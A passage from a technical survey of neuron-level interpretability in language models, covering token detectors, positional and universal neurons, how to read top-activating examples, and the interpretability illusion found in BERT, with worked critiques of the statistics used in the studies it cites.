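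If these neurons were specialised in code or mathematics, some should have become active when the dataset changed. Dewulf and colleagues conclude that the neurons inherently contribute little to the model. That seems likely for most of the 28% in Laguna-XS.2, but the test can't rule out neurons that respond only to very rare patterns. A neuron that reaches ten times the layer's median on one token in a million, and is silent otherwise, has an average size of 1% of the median and would count as dead on every dataset. The datasets are also mostly English, so a neuron that responds only to Thai would look dead on all four. The team attributes the effect to Muon and calls the result preliminary. Meta didn't use Muon for OPT, so Muon can't explain OPT's dead neurons.

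### Token detectors

Among the neurons that did activate, Voita and colleagues looked for ones that respond to particular tokens whatever comes before them. They used over 5 million tokens and applied three rules:

1. At most five different tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Of these tokens, keep only those on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time.
3. The tokens that remain must still account for at least 95% of the activations.

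In effect, the rules require 95% recall on each token and 95% precision on the group. They exclude the beginning-of-text marker because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. The following example of an invented neuron shows how the rules work together.

| Token | Occurrences | Activations | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| " weather" | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| " Weather" | 100 | 97 | 97% |
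| " climate" | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| All others | about 5 million | 13 | almost 0% |

The three named tokens account for 647 of 660 activations, or 98%, so the neuron passes the first rule. The second rule removes " climate", leaving two tokens that account for only 89% of the activations, so the neuron fails. An analyst reading its strongest examples might still have called it a weather neuron, a fair but incomplete description.

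In the 66B model, 5,351 neurons passed the test. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Together they cover over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary, and those in each layer mostly cover tokens that earlier layers don't. Token detectors make up only about 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons.

Voita and colleagues extended the same approach to three-token sequences, allowing up to 50 different sequences per neuron and keeping the 95% thresholds. The number of sequences with a detector rose sharply at the 30B model.

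The published rules set no minimum for how often a token must occur. A neuron that activates three times in 5 million tokens, on three tokens that each occur only once, passes every rule with perfect scores. Since many neurons in the early layers activate very rarely, some of the 5,351 may have passed this way. Requiring at least 20 occurrences of each token would remove such cases but would also miss detectors for rare tokens.

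Voita and colleagues also found that over 80% of the detectors had output weights pointing away from the tokens that activated them, which would tend to erase the current word from the residual stream. A "school" detector may help the model stop representing "school" and move on to predicting what comes next.

### Neurons that respond to position

While studying dead neurons, the same team noticed some that activated only on the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. To find neurons like this automatically, they measured the mutual information between position and activity, which is how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron is active:

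I = (1/T) × Σ [ f_p ln(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) ln((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions (2,048), f_p is the activation frequency at position p, f is the overall frequency, and the sum runs over all positions. A term that starts with a factor of zero counts as zero. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if its value of I was above 0.05.

A neuron that is always active in the first half of positions and never in the second has f = 0.5. In the first half, f_p is 1 and the bracket is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In the second half, f_p is 0 and the other term gives the same value, so the average is also 0.69, the highest score possible. A neuron that is active 10% of the time in the first half and 5% in the second has f = 0.075. The bracket is 0.0041 in the first half and 0.0051 in the second, so the average is about 0.005.

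| Neuron | I | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Active on exactly the first half of positions | 0.69 | yes |
| Active 30% of the time in the first half, 5% in the second | 0.06 | yes |
| Active 10% of the time in the first half, 5% in the second | 0.005 | no |
| Active on exactly the first 10 of 2,048 positions | 0.03 | no |

Voita and colleagues describe the selected neurons as depending on position rather than content. The table suggests this is too strong near the cutoff. The 30% neuron passes, but it is inactive on 70% of tokens in the half where it is most active, so something other than position must help determine when it activates. The neuron in the last row fails, although position completely determines its activity. This is because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the neuron is active, which is very low for a neuron that is nearly always inactive. With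 natural logarithms, a neuron that is active at exactly the first n positions fails if n is 17 or less, so the test misses some of the behaviour that prompted the search. Dividing I by its maximum possible value given the neuron's overall activation frequency would correct this.

The estimate also requires enough texts. With K texts, chance adds roughly 1/(2K) to the score of a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on position. That is about 0.05 for ten texts and 0.0005 for a thousand.

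A neuron that seems to respond to position may also be responding to content, since the first tokens of a document are often titles. Voita and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that the pattern was the same in Wikipedia articles, mathematics exercises and code. Some of the neurons they found switch on and off at regular intervals. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten such neurons have the same pattern shifted by different amounts, so that together they cover every position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no such oscillating neurons. Their positional neurons have broader patterns, such as being active only before a certain point.

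They also trained two small models, one with the usual position signal added to its input and one without. The model without it still developed neurons that responded strongly to position, but none that switched on and off at intervals. Those appeared only in the model with the signal, and only in the longest of three training runs. The network therefore partly computes position itself, and a description of a neuron based only on words may miss its response to position.

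### Neurons that recur in other models

The tests so far require the analyst to know what to look for. The comparison of GPT-2 models by Gurnee and colleagues does not, because it selects neurons that have a close match in a separately trained model, on the assumption that these are more likely to mean something. They measured the match between neuron i in one model and neuron j in another by the Pearson correlation of their activations:

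ρ(i, j) = average of (v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

With 98,304 candidates, the highest correlation that neuron i reaches will be well above zero even if no real counterpart exists. The randomly rotated activations, in which each coordinate is a random mixture of a layer's neurons, show how far above. The excess correlation is the difference, averaged over the four other models m:

excess(i) = average over m of [ highest ρ with a real neuron − highest ρ with a random mixture ]

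For example, if a neuron's best real match averages 0.72 and its best mixture averages 0.18, its excess correlation is 0.54. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons above 0.5 universal, while acknowledging that no cutoff is correct in principle. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed (about 1.3%). The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small, a difference they couldn't fully explain. The models being compared had the same design and training data, so matches between different families would probably be rarer.

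The calculation doesn't require a full record of activations either. Gurnee and colleagues kept running sums for each neuron and a running sum of products for each pair, leaving out padding, newlines and the beginning-of-text marker. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows the method at a smaller scale, using 5 million tokens. It measures five GPT-2 Small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps to see whether neurons keep their matches as training continues.

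Two neurons with a correlation of 0.5 can still differ in much of what they respond to. For example, two on-off neurons that are each active on 1% of tokens correlate at about 0.5 if half of each neuron's activations fall on the same tokens. Both could respond to one property on those tokens and to unrelated things when they activate separately.

Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons had lower activation frequencies, strongly negative average pre-activations, and high skew and kurtosis. Their pre-activations were usually well below zero and occasionally far above it. Other neurons typically had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one would expect monosemantic neurons to have high skew and kurtosis.

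A neuron with high kurtosis doesn't necessarily respond to a single property. The on-off example earlier showed that ten rare properties can produce the same kurtosis as one, and under superposition, neurons tend to combine rare properties in this way. Neuron 111 of Pythia-70M, which activated on many unrelated phrases in the previous section, would probably have high kurtosis too. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, but they also found many near-duplicates. One explanation they suggested is that the duplicates respond to the same common properties but to different rare ones. High kurtosis is a good reason to look at a neuron first, but the analyst still has to check whether it has one meaning.

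### Testing hundreds of labels at once

To sort the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit or is a plural noun. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known:

reduction = 1 − [ (1 − β) σ²(no) + β σ²(yes) ] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens labelled yes, σ²(yes) and σ²(no) are the variances of the activation within each group, and σ² is the variance over all tokens. The score is 1 if the label determines the activation exactly, and 0 if the two groups have the same average.

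Suppose 2% of tokens are plural nouns, and a neuron's activations have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 on those tokens, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1 on all others. The variance within the groups is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.118. The difference between the means adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 3² = 0.176, so the total variance is 0.294. Separating plural nouns from other tokens therefore reduces the variance by 1 − 0.118/0.294, or about 60%.

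If the property were present on only 0.1% of tokens and everything else stayed the same, the reduction would fall to about 8%. The neuron would respond to the property just as strongly, but that response would make up only a small part of its variance. The score therefore depends on how common the property is in the corpus, which makes scores for different properties hard to compare. But the score ignores sign, so it works equally well for gated neurons whose readable pattern is in their negative activations.

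Labels for spelling and capital letters came from simple rules applied to the vocabulary, and grammatical tags came from the language-processing library spaCy. For subject matter, the team used the Pile's source labels and topics that they had named by hand after a statistical topic model grouped the text. The neurons fell into six main families.

| Family | What the activation depends on | How the team found it | Where it is common |
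|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Whether the current token is a particular word or word fragment | Vocabulary labels | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter, and more weakly any token beginning with it | Vocabulary labels | Not reported separately |
| Previous-token | The token just before the current one | Vocabulary labels shifted by one position | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Distance from the start of the text | Mutual information, as for OPT | Layers 0 to 2 |
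| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar | spaCy tags | Throughout the model |
| Semantic | Topics, places, languages or types of document | Source labels and topics | Not reported |

Unigram neurons were the most common. A word often has four tokens, since it can appear with or without a capital and with or without a space in front, so the team also split activations by whether the token was a whole word, the start of a word or a later fragment. The token "an", for example, can be an article or the start of "anagram". Some neurons that looked like duplicates responded differently to these variants, a difference that a single average per token would hide. The team also found universal alphabet neurons, a subclass of unigram neurons, for 18 of the 26 letters.

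The team discovered previous-token neurons almost by accident. They found one neuron that activated when the preceding token contained a comma, then repeated the word tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more. These neurons would look meaningless in a table of average activations by current token, so a second table by previous token is useful.

The mutual-information test for position seems to work with GELU as well as ReLU. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results with the above-zero rule for GPT-2, which uses GELU, and OPT, which uses ReLU. The test has no comparable confirmation for gated neurons, where the analyst would first have to choose a threshold.

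Semantic neurons included ones for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and one for medical text. They were the hardest to test because few suitable labels exist, and the team expects that many interpretable neurons remain unclassified. A list of neuron families therefore partly reflects which labels were easy to make. Running several hundred tests on over a thousand neurons can also produce many accidental or indirect matches, so the best score for each neuron needs correcting for the number of tests.

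Some of the most distinctive neurons stood out by their weights instead, including entropy neurons, which change how confident the model's prediction is and aren't tied to any readable kind of text. Almost all neurons with very high activation frequencies had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, and most were in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know why. Such neurons rarely have close matches in other models, and a reader is unlikely to learn much from a list of top examples for a neuron that is active nearly everywhere.

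### Groups of neurons and gated models

Later work has used more than the activations of individual neurons to sort them. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens. In the last layer of models including Pythia, they fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in prediction error. In Pythia-410M, about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 70, had a much larger effect than the rest. Another 11% or so had effects that declined steadily with rank, and the remaining 87% had very little effect.

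They then correlated the activations of these neurons with each other. They report that the influential neurons tend to be active together and inactive when other neurons are active. A statistic computed for one neuron alone would miss this. The evidence is fairly thin, however. The sample was 25,088 tokens, so a neuron that activates once in 10,000 tokens would activate only two or three times. They also chose the neurons for their effect on rare tokens and measured the correlations on the same kind of tokens, so some joint activity is to be expected.

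For gated models, Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons without running the model on any text. They compare the directions of a neuron's gate, linear input and output vectors, and treat a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clearly different from zero. An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects to the residual stream, while a depletion neuron removes that direction. In the conditional versions of these classes, the gate detects something else, which determines whether the neuron adds or removes the direction. In two other classes, the output vector aligns only with the gate vector or with neither input vector.

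Across 12 gated models, enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers and depletion in the later ones. In GPT-2, by contrast, the very active neurons with opposed weights were mostly near the start, so rules of thumb from ungated models may not apply to gated ones. Sorting by weights is also unaffected by gaps in the corpus and needs no threshold for "active". But it only shows how a neuron's output relates to its input directions. To learn which words or topics those directions correspond to, the analyst still has to look at text that activates the neuron.

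## Reading the examples that activate a neuron most

The quickest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to read its top-activating examples, the passages on which its activation is highest. These often suggest a pattern within minutes. But they come from the top of the neuron's range, so the pattern may not hold for most of its activations.

### From a ranked list to candidate patterns

The procedure has five steps:

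1. Score each passage by its peak activation, the highest value at any of its tokens, and sort the passages by score.
2. Remove near-duplicates and refill the list from further down.
3. Show each passage with its context and the activation at every token.
4. Write down every candidate pattern, including those that only a few passages fit.
5. Go through the list again and mark which patterns each passage fits, if any.

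Which excerpts appear depends on how they are scored. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) ranked 512-token excerpts by average activation instead of peak activation. An excerpt with a single activation of 10 and zeros elsewhere has an average of about 0.02, so it ranks below an excerpt with an activation of 0.1 at every token. Ranking by average therefore favours a neuron's responses to whole topics over its responses to single words.

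How the display marks active tokens also matters. Kopf and colleagues highlighted a token if its activation was positive and in the top tenth for its own excerpt. This rule can highlight up to 51 tokens in a 512-token excerpt even if the neuron is barely active there. Using one colour scale for the whole list avoids this. The pattern that activates the neuron must lie in the active token or the text before it, but the text after it may hint at what the neuron helps to predict.

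The last step is easy to skip, but it shows how much of the list each pattern covers. Readers who skip it tend to remember the passages that fit a pattern and forget the rest.

### The study of 160 neurons by Geva and colleagues

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had people read the examples that most activated each of 160 neurons in a transformer, ten chosen at random from each layer. The model had 16 layers, 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer and 247 million parameters, and was trained on WikiText-103.

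"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" split the training text into sentences and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. It treated the text up to each token as a separate example, called a prefix. The sentence "I love dogs" gives three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A top example therefore always ends at the token where the neuron was active, which makes it easier to read. But the experiment could not detect responses to patterns that span more than one sentence.

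Graduate students in language processing, one per neuron, read the 25 prefixes that activated it most. They looked for patterns that occurred in at least three prefixes, described each pattern, and classified it as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a shared topic). They also marked which patterns each prefix contained.

| Layer | Neuron | Pattern | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow |
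| 6 | 2546 | Military text ending with "base" or "bases" | Both |
| 10 | 2997 | Something is part of a group | Semantic |
| 13 | 2989 | Ends inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7" | Semantic |
| 16 | 1935 | Television shows | Semantic |

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often shared their last word. Semantic patterns became more common in layers 10 to 16.

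The team also tested this difference between layers without relying on human judgement. They took 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer, and removed the first, the last or a random token from each neuron's top 50 examples. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but this effect was weaker in the upper layers. Because the team had selected examples with extreme activations, almost any edit would tend to lower them, so comparing the three kinds of removal is more informative than the size of any one drop. The comparison supports the claim that upper-layer neurons depend less on the final word.

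In the reading experiment, Geva and colleagues assumed that a pattern would be unlikely to occur three times in randomly drawn sentences, but they did not test this by giving the students random lists. The assumption is right for some patterns, since three of 25 random sentences would hardly ever end in "substitutes". It is much less safe for topics. If a corpus divided evenly into 20 topics, about 2.5 of them, on average, would appear at least three times in 25 random sentences. The students were also looking for patterns, and nobody else read the same lists independently. The semantic findings in the upper layers are therefore less certain than the shallow ones in the lower layers.

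The one list published in full, for neuron 895 in layer 5, shows how much depends on the reader. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end with the word "press", whether this means pushing a button, a news conference or a wrestling move. The student also recorded a second pattern, "press/news related", which fits four prefixes. Three of those also end with "press", so only the one ending in "news" is separate evidence for the second pattern. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron therefore doesn't mean that the average neuron has 3.6 distinct meanings.

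Three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two end with "switched", but a pattern requires three. "She decides not to press" also appears twice, differing only in capitalisation, so removing duplicates would have made room for another example. Many of the prefixes are about video games, which the student did not list as a pattern. That may have been right, because Wikipedia articles on games probably use "press" often. Comparing the list with other sentences that end in "press" would show whether the neuron activates more strongly on text about games.

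### What the top of the range hides

The 25 prefixes are a tiny fraction of those that activate such a neuron. Geva and colleagues found that 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical prefix. Even at 10%, an average neuron would be active about 10 million times over the 100 million tokens of WikiText-103, and the top 25 would make up one 400,000th of its activations. They may share a clear pattern while the moderate activations have a different one, or none.

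A list of the highest activations leaves out negative ones. This did not matter for the model Geva and colleagues studied, because ReLU activations are never negative, but studying a gated neuron requires a second list that starts from the most negative value.

The top examples can also leave out one of the things a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to months and place names, and each occurs a million times in the corpus. Its activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both, but average 4 on months and 3 on place names. The top 25 activations would all be above about 8.05, which is 4.05 standard deviations above the average for months and 5.05 above the average for place names. On average, only 0.2 of the 25 would be place names, although the neuron responds to them just as often and three-quarters as strongly. A difference in how often the two occur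 would have a similar effect.

### Which part of the range carries the effect

Moderate activations would be less of a concern if they hardly affected the model's output. The most direct measurement of their effect comes from a vision model. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the model's accuracy and prediction error changed on each image. They treated each channel as a neuron and averaged its activations over the image. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total impact came from the images that activated it most.

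| Images included, from the highest activation down | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% by activation had over seven times the average impact, but there are so few of these images that they account for very little of the total impact. Images with lower activations can also show different content. For example, neuron 136 in the last block responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

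The shares in the last column are close to what we would expect if impact were proportional to activation and activations followed an exponential distribution (in which larger values become steadily rarer). Under those assumptions, the top 0.2%, 2% and 10% would account for 1.4%, 9.8% and 33% of the impact. The match may be a coincidence, and the shares may not carry over to language models, where many neurons are inactive on most tokens.

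In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from language models, although their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. They recorded activations on texts with known topics and found that each topic's values clustered around their own average. On news articles, for example, coordinate 1525 of Llama-3.2-3B was mainly associated with science and technology. Texts with activations near its average were about computer chips, while those near the upper end were about the business side of technology, such as subscription prices. Someone who read only the top examples might have called it a business coordinate.

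They then tested whether these ranges affect the model's output. For each topic, they set a coordinate to zero only when its value fell within 2.5 standard deviations of that topic's average, and compared this with setting it to zero everywhere. In a GPT-2 model that they had trained to sort texts into 14 categories, both methods cut accuracy on the target category by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 15 points when they zeroed the coordinates everywhere, but by only 1.5 points when they zeroed them only within the range. In Llama, zeroing only within the range still cut accuracy on the other categories by 66 points, compared with 91 points for zeroing everywhere.

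These results suggest that different parts of a coordinate's range carry different information. However, removing one range changes fewer activations than removing the whole coordinate, so it would probably do less damage even if the ranges had no distinct meanings. A fairer test would compare it with removing a randomly chosen range of equal size.

### Sampling beyond the top

The simplest remedy is to divide the activation range into bands and read a few examples from each. The bands can have equal width or contain equal numbers of activations, and this choice strongly affects which examples are read. Suppose a neuron activates a million times, with exponentially distributed values. Its highest activation would be about 14 times its average. If the range were split into ten bands of equal width, the lowest would contain about 75% of all activations. Deciles, which contain equal numbers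 of activations, would divide the range very differently. The top decile would stretch from 2.3 times the average to the maximum and include eight of the ten equal-width bands.

Equal-width bands are therefore better for seeing how the meaning changes with activation strength, and deciles are better for seeing what a typical activation looks like. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises Anthropic for showing examples from equal-width bands. It points out that Anthropic named a sparse autoencoder feature after the Golden Gate Bridge, although by Anthropic's own measure the median text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. This is a fair objection to the name as a summary of when the feature is active, but the name could still describe the feature's strongest activations well.

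Another option is to sample tokens in proportion to the size of their activation, ignoring its sign. A token with an activation of 10 is then ten times as likely to be chosen as one with an activation of 1, so the sample favours strong activations but can still include weaker ones. If 30 of 100 sampled examples are months, then months account for 30% of the neuron's total absolute activation, give or take about nine percentage points. If the neuron's effect is roughly proportional to its activation, this also estimates how much of its effect falls on months.

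The summary statistics already include the average activation for each vocabulary token. These averages cover the whole range of activations and need no sampling. In the earlier example, both months and place names would stand out in them. But the averages miss patterns that depend on context, such as neuron 2989's time ranges, so they can't replace reading examples.

### Clustering the examples before reading them

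If a neuron has several meanings, its examples may be easier to read in separate groups. Kopf and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of average activations, which includes much weaker activations than a list of the top 25. They converted each excerpt into a vector representing its overall meaning, grouped the vectors into five clusters, and had a language model describe the 20 excerpts with the highest activations in each cluster. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but the descriptions of its clusters included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

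This doesn't prove that the neuron has unrelated meanings. The vectors represent whole excerpts of 512 tokens, so the clusters may reflect the excerpts' topics rather than what the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds only to "press" could produce one cluster about football and another about video games. Clustering vectors of only the active token and the words just before it should reduce this problem. The method also produces five clusters for every neuron, however many meanings it has. Kopf and colleagues therefore compare the five descriptions and treat a neuron as monosemantic if the descriptions are similar.

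Each description was tested by having a language model write texts that fit it. The description's score is an estimate of how often such a text activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for single descriptions that OpenAI had published earlier. But the average over all five was 0.65, so the advantage comes from picking the best one. With clusters built from random sentences, the best of five still scored 0.68. Clustering therefore seems to produce one good description more reliably than five good ones.

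### Splitting descriptions instead of examples

*NeuronScope*, which Liu and colleagues used to count meanings per neuron, separates the meanings at a later stage. GPT-4o first reads the top examples and writes several rough explanations. It then splits these into single conditions, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and the program keeps the most central one from each group as a separate description. Finally, GPT-4o revises each description for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round, and keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

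The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in all 12 layers tested. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Because the baseline was the same method without rewriting, this shows that rewriting helps, but not that several descriptions predict better than one. Liu and colleagues compared their method with the single descriptions of Choi and colleagues only through side-by-side examples.

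Those examples also suggest that a neuron may have fewer meanings than descriptions. Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama has three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Each is a broader version of the one before, so they look more like one meaning at three levels of detail.

The method can also lose meanings. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, one of the rough explanations was about words such as "calculate" and "compute", but the six final descriptions are all about programming symbols, comments or faulty code. The calculation meaning may have been lost because the clustering algorithm discards conditions that don't fit clearly into any group. The finding of about five meanings per Llama neuron therefore needs caution. It also comes from the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer studied,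 which may well have more meanings than most.

### How neurons compare with sparse autoencoder features

Geva and colleagues found a pattern for every neuron, but a later reading experiment was much less encouraging. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the neurons in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B with the features of a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder. It also tested a version of the neurons that kept only the ten largest activations at each token. One author read the ten texts that most activated each unit, for 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind each unit was. The texts came from a corpus of 200 million tokens.

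| Unit | Superficial pattern | Conceptual pattern | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten largest activations per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons and autoencoder features were almost equally readable, mainly because most of both had no readable pattern. With a sample of 50 neurons, the true share with a readable pattern could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%, so a moderate difference between the two is still possible. Transcoder features were clearly more readable, mostly because more of them had superficial patterns.

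The gap between 14 of 50 neurons here and all 160 in the earlier study probably comes partly from the instructions. Geva and colleagues asked for any pattern in three of 25 prefixes, while Ye and colleagues asked whether the texts as a whole showed a clear one. Unlike the neurons in the earlier study, Gemma's are also gated. Ye and colleagues counted only positive activations, so some of the 36 unreadable neurons may have a clear pattern on the negative side.

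Autoencoder features scored slightly higher than neurons in an automatic test, in which a language model described each unit from its examples and then predicted where it would be active. The predictions scored 0.78 for autoencoder features and 0.71 for neurons, but the score for neurons rose to 0.77 when the team kept only the ten largest activations per token. This agrees with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons look more coherent at the top of their range. The same test gave 0.68 for a model with random weights, so the score of 0.71 when all neuron activations were kept is weak evidence that the descriptions capture something the model learned.

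Ye and colleagues also matched each neuron with the transcoder feature whose output vector was most similar to its own. Only 527 of the 9,216 neurons had a near-duplicate, while 3,780 had no close match. In samples of 50 from each group, 23 of the neurons with a near-duplicate had a readable pattern, compared with 9 of those with no close match. An analyst with a transcoder for the same layer could use this match to decide which neurons to read first.

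## When the same neuron looks different on different corpora

On Quora questions, coordinate 221 in the last layer of BERT looks like a detector for questions about what songs mean. The sentences that activate it most are questions about Eric Clapton's "Angel", Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill" and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences open with a date and report an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. On novels, the top sentences describe a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

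Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues called this effect an interpretability illusion in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). In a pilot study, they had found clear meanings for many neurons on one corpus, but many of these meanings disappeared on a second corpus. They then studied how common the effect is and what causes it.

### The experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT. The model places a special marker at the start of every text, and its last layer represents that marker as a vector of 768 numbers, which people often use as a summary of the whole sentence. The researchers treated each coordinate of this vector as a neuron, so each neuron had one activation per sentence. For comparison, they also ranked sentences along random directions, each a random mixture of all the coordinates.

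Annotators then read sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten chosen at random. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not which of the three kinds it was. They looked for any property that at least three sentences shared, whether in subject, wording or form. Two annotators read each set, and the table shows how often both found a pattern.

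| Corpus | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

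The patterns in top-activating sentences were also stronger than those in random sentences. When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten top-activating sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 of ten random sentences. So a neuron's top-activating sentences do share real patterns, at least outside the novels, where the difference was much smaller.

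Random directions produced lists of top examples that were just as readable as those from neurons. A readable list is therefore no evidence that a particular neuron is special, since almost any mixture of neurons would have produced one.

Across the four corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging those that meant the same thing. If each neuron had one stable meaning, the average should be close to one. However, this average probably comes from very few neurons. Each of the 25 neuron sets comes from a single corpus, so comparing a neuron across corpora requires more than one set for that neuron. Eight neurons, each examined on about three corpora, would fit the counts.

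The figure also depends on how the annotators worded their patterns. They recorded "quoted songs" for Quora and "long blocks of quoted text" for novels, and a neuron that responded to quotation marks could produce both.

### Why the patterns change, and why there are patterns at all

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three compatible explanations. One is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors showed four distinct clusters, and a linear classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. The highest activations in each corpus therefore come from a different region, which contains different kinds of sentence.

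This explains the differences between corpora, but not the patterns within each one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute those patterns to local clustering, in which BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one sentence has an extreme value on some coordinate, sentences much like it will have nearly the same value and will also appear at the top of the list.

Suppose a corpus has 100 topics with 1,000 sentences each. Along some direction, the topic averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and sentences within each topic vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest topic average will typically be about 2.5 and the next about 2.15. The ten highest sentences will all lie above roughly 3.2, and nearly all of them will come from the topic with the highest average. The list would be about one subject, although nothing about the direction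 singles that subject out. A second corpus with different topics would produce an equally coherent list about something else. This would also happen along a random direction, which fits the 82% in the table.

To test for clustering, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar a direction's top ten sentences were to each other, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. They calculated how much the two distributions overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but it was less certain in each of the two Wikipedia corpora separately. Both averages are close to zero, so the top sentences were usually much less alike than true neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues also point out that the test can't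 distinguish a local cluster from a property the direction really tracks, since both would make the top sentences similar.

Unusual sentences make the lists even less varied. One Quora question, about a word in a Dr. Dre song, was among the top ten for 56 different coordinates. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. Many song questions contain quotation marks inside quotation marks, which may partly explain why they appeared for coordinate 221. The illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences, so outliers do not fully explain it. Counting how many neurons' lists each passage appears in is still useful, because a passage that tops dozens of lists reveals little about any one neuron.

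The third explanation is that readers see patterns that aren't there. The six annotators reported from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per direction, though some of this variation may be because they read different sets. Their disagreements about the same set are better evidence. Annotators disagreed about whether a set had a pattern for 38% of the random sets, but for only 8% of the neuron sets.

Both annotators found a pattern in four sets of random sentences, and only one did in another 11. That is 19 positive readings out of 58, so a single annotator would have reported a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Geva and colleagues relied on one annotator per neuron. Requiring two to agree cut the false positives by more than half. Both annotators found a pattern in about 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences, so over-reading can't explain most of those patterns.

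### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

A pattern that appears in only one corpus may still be something the model represents, so Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept, with mathematics as an example:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
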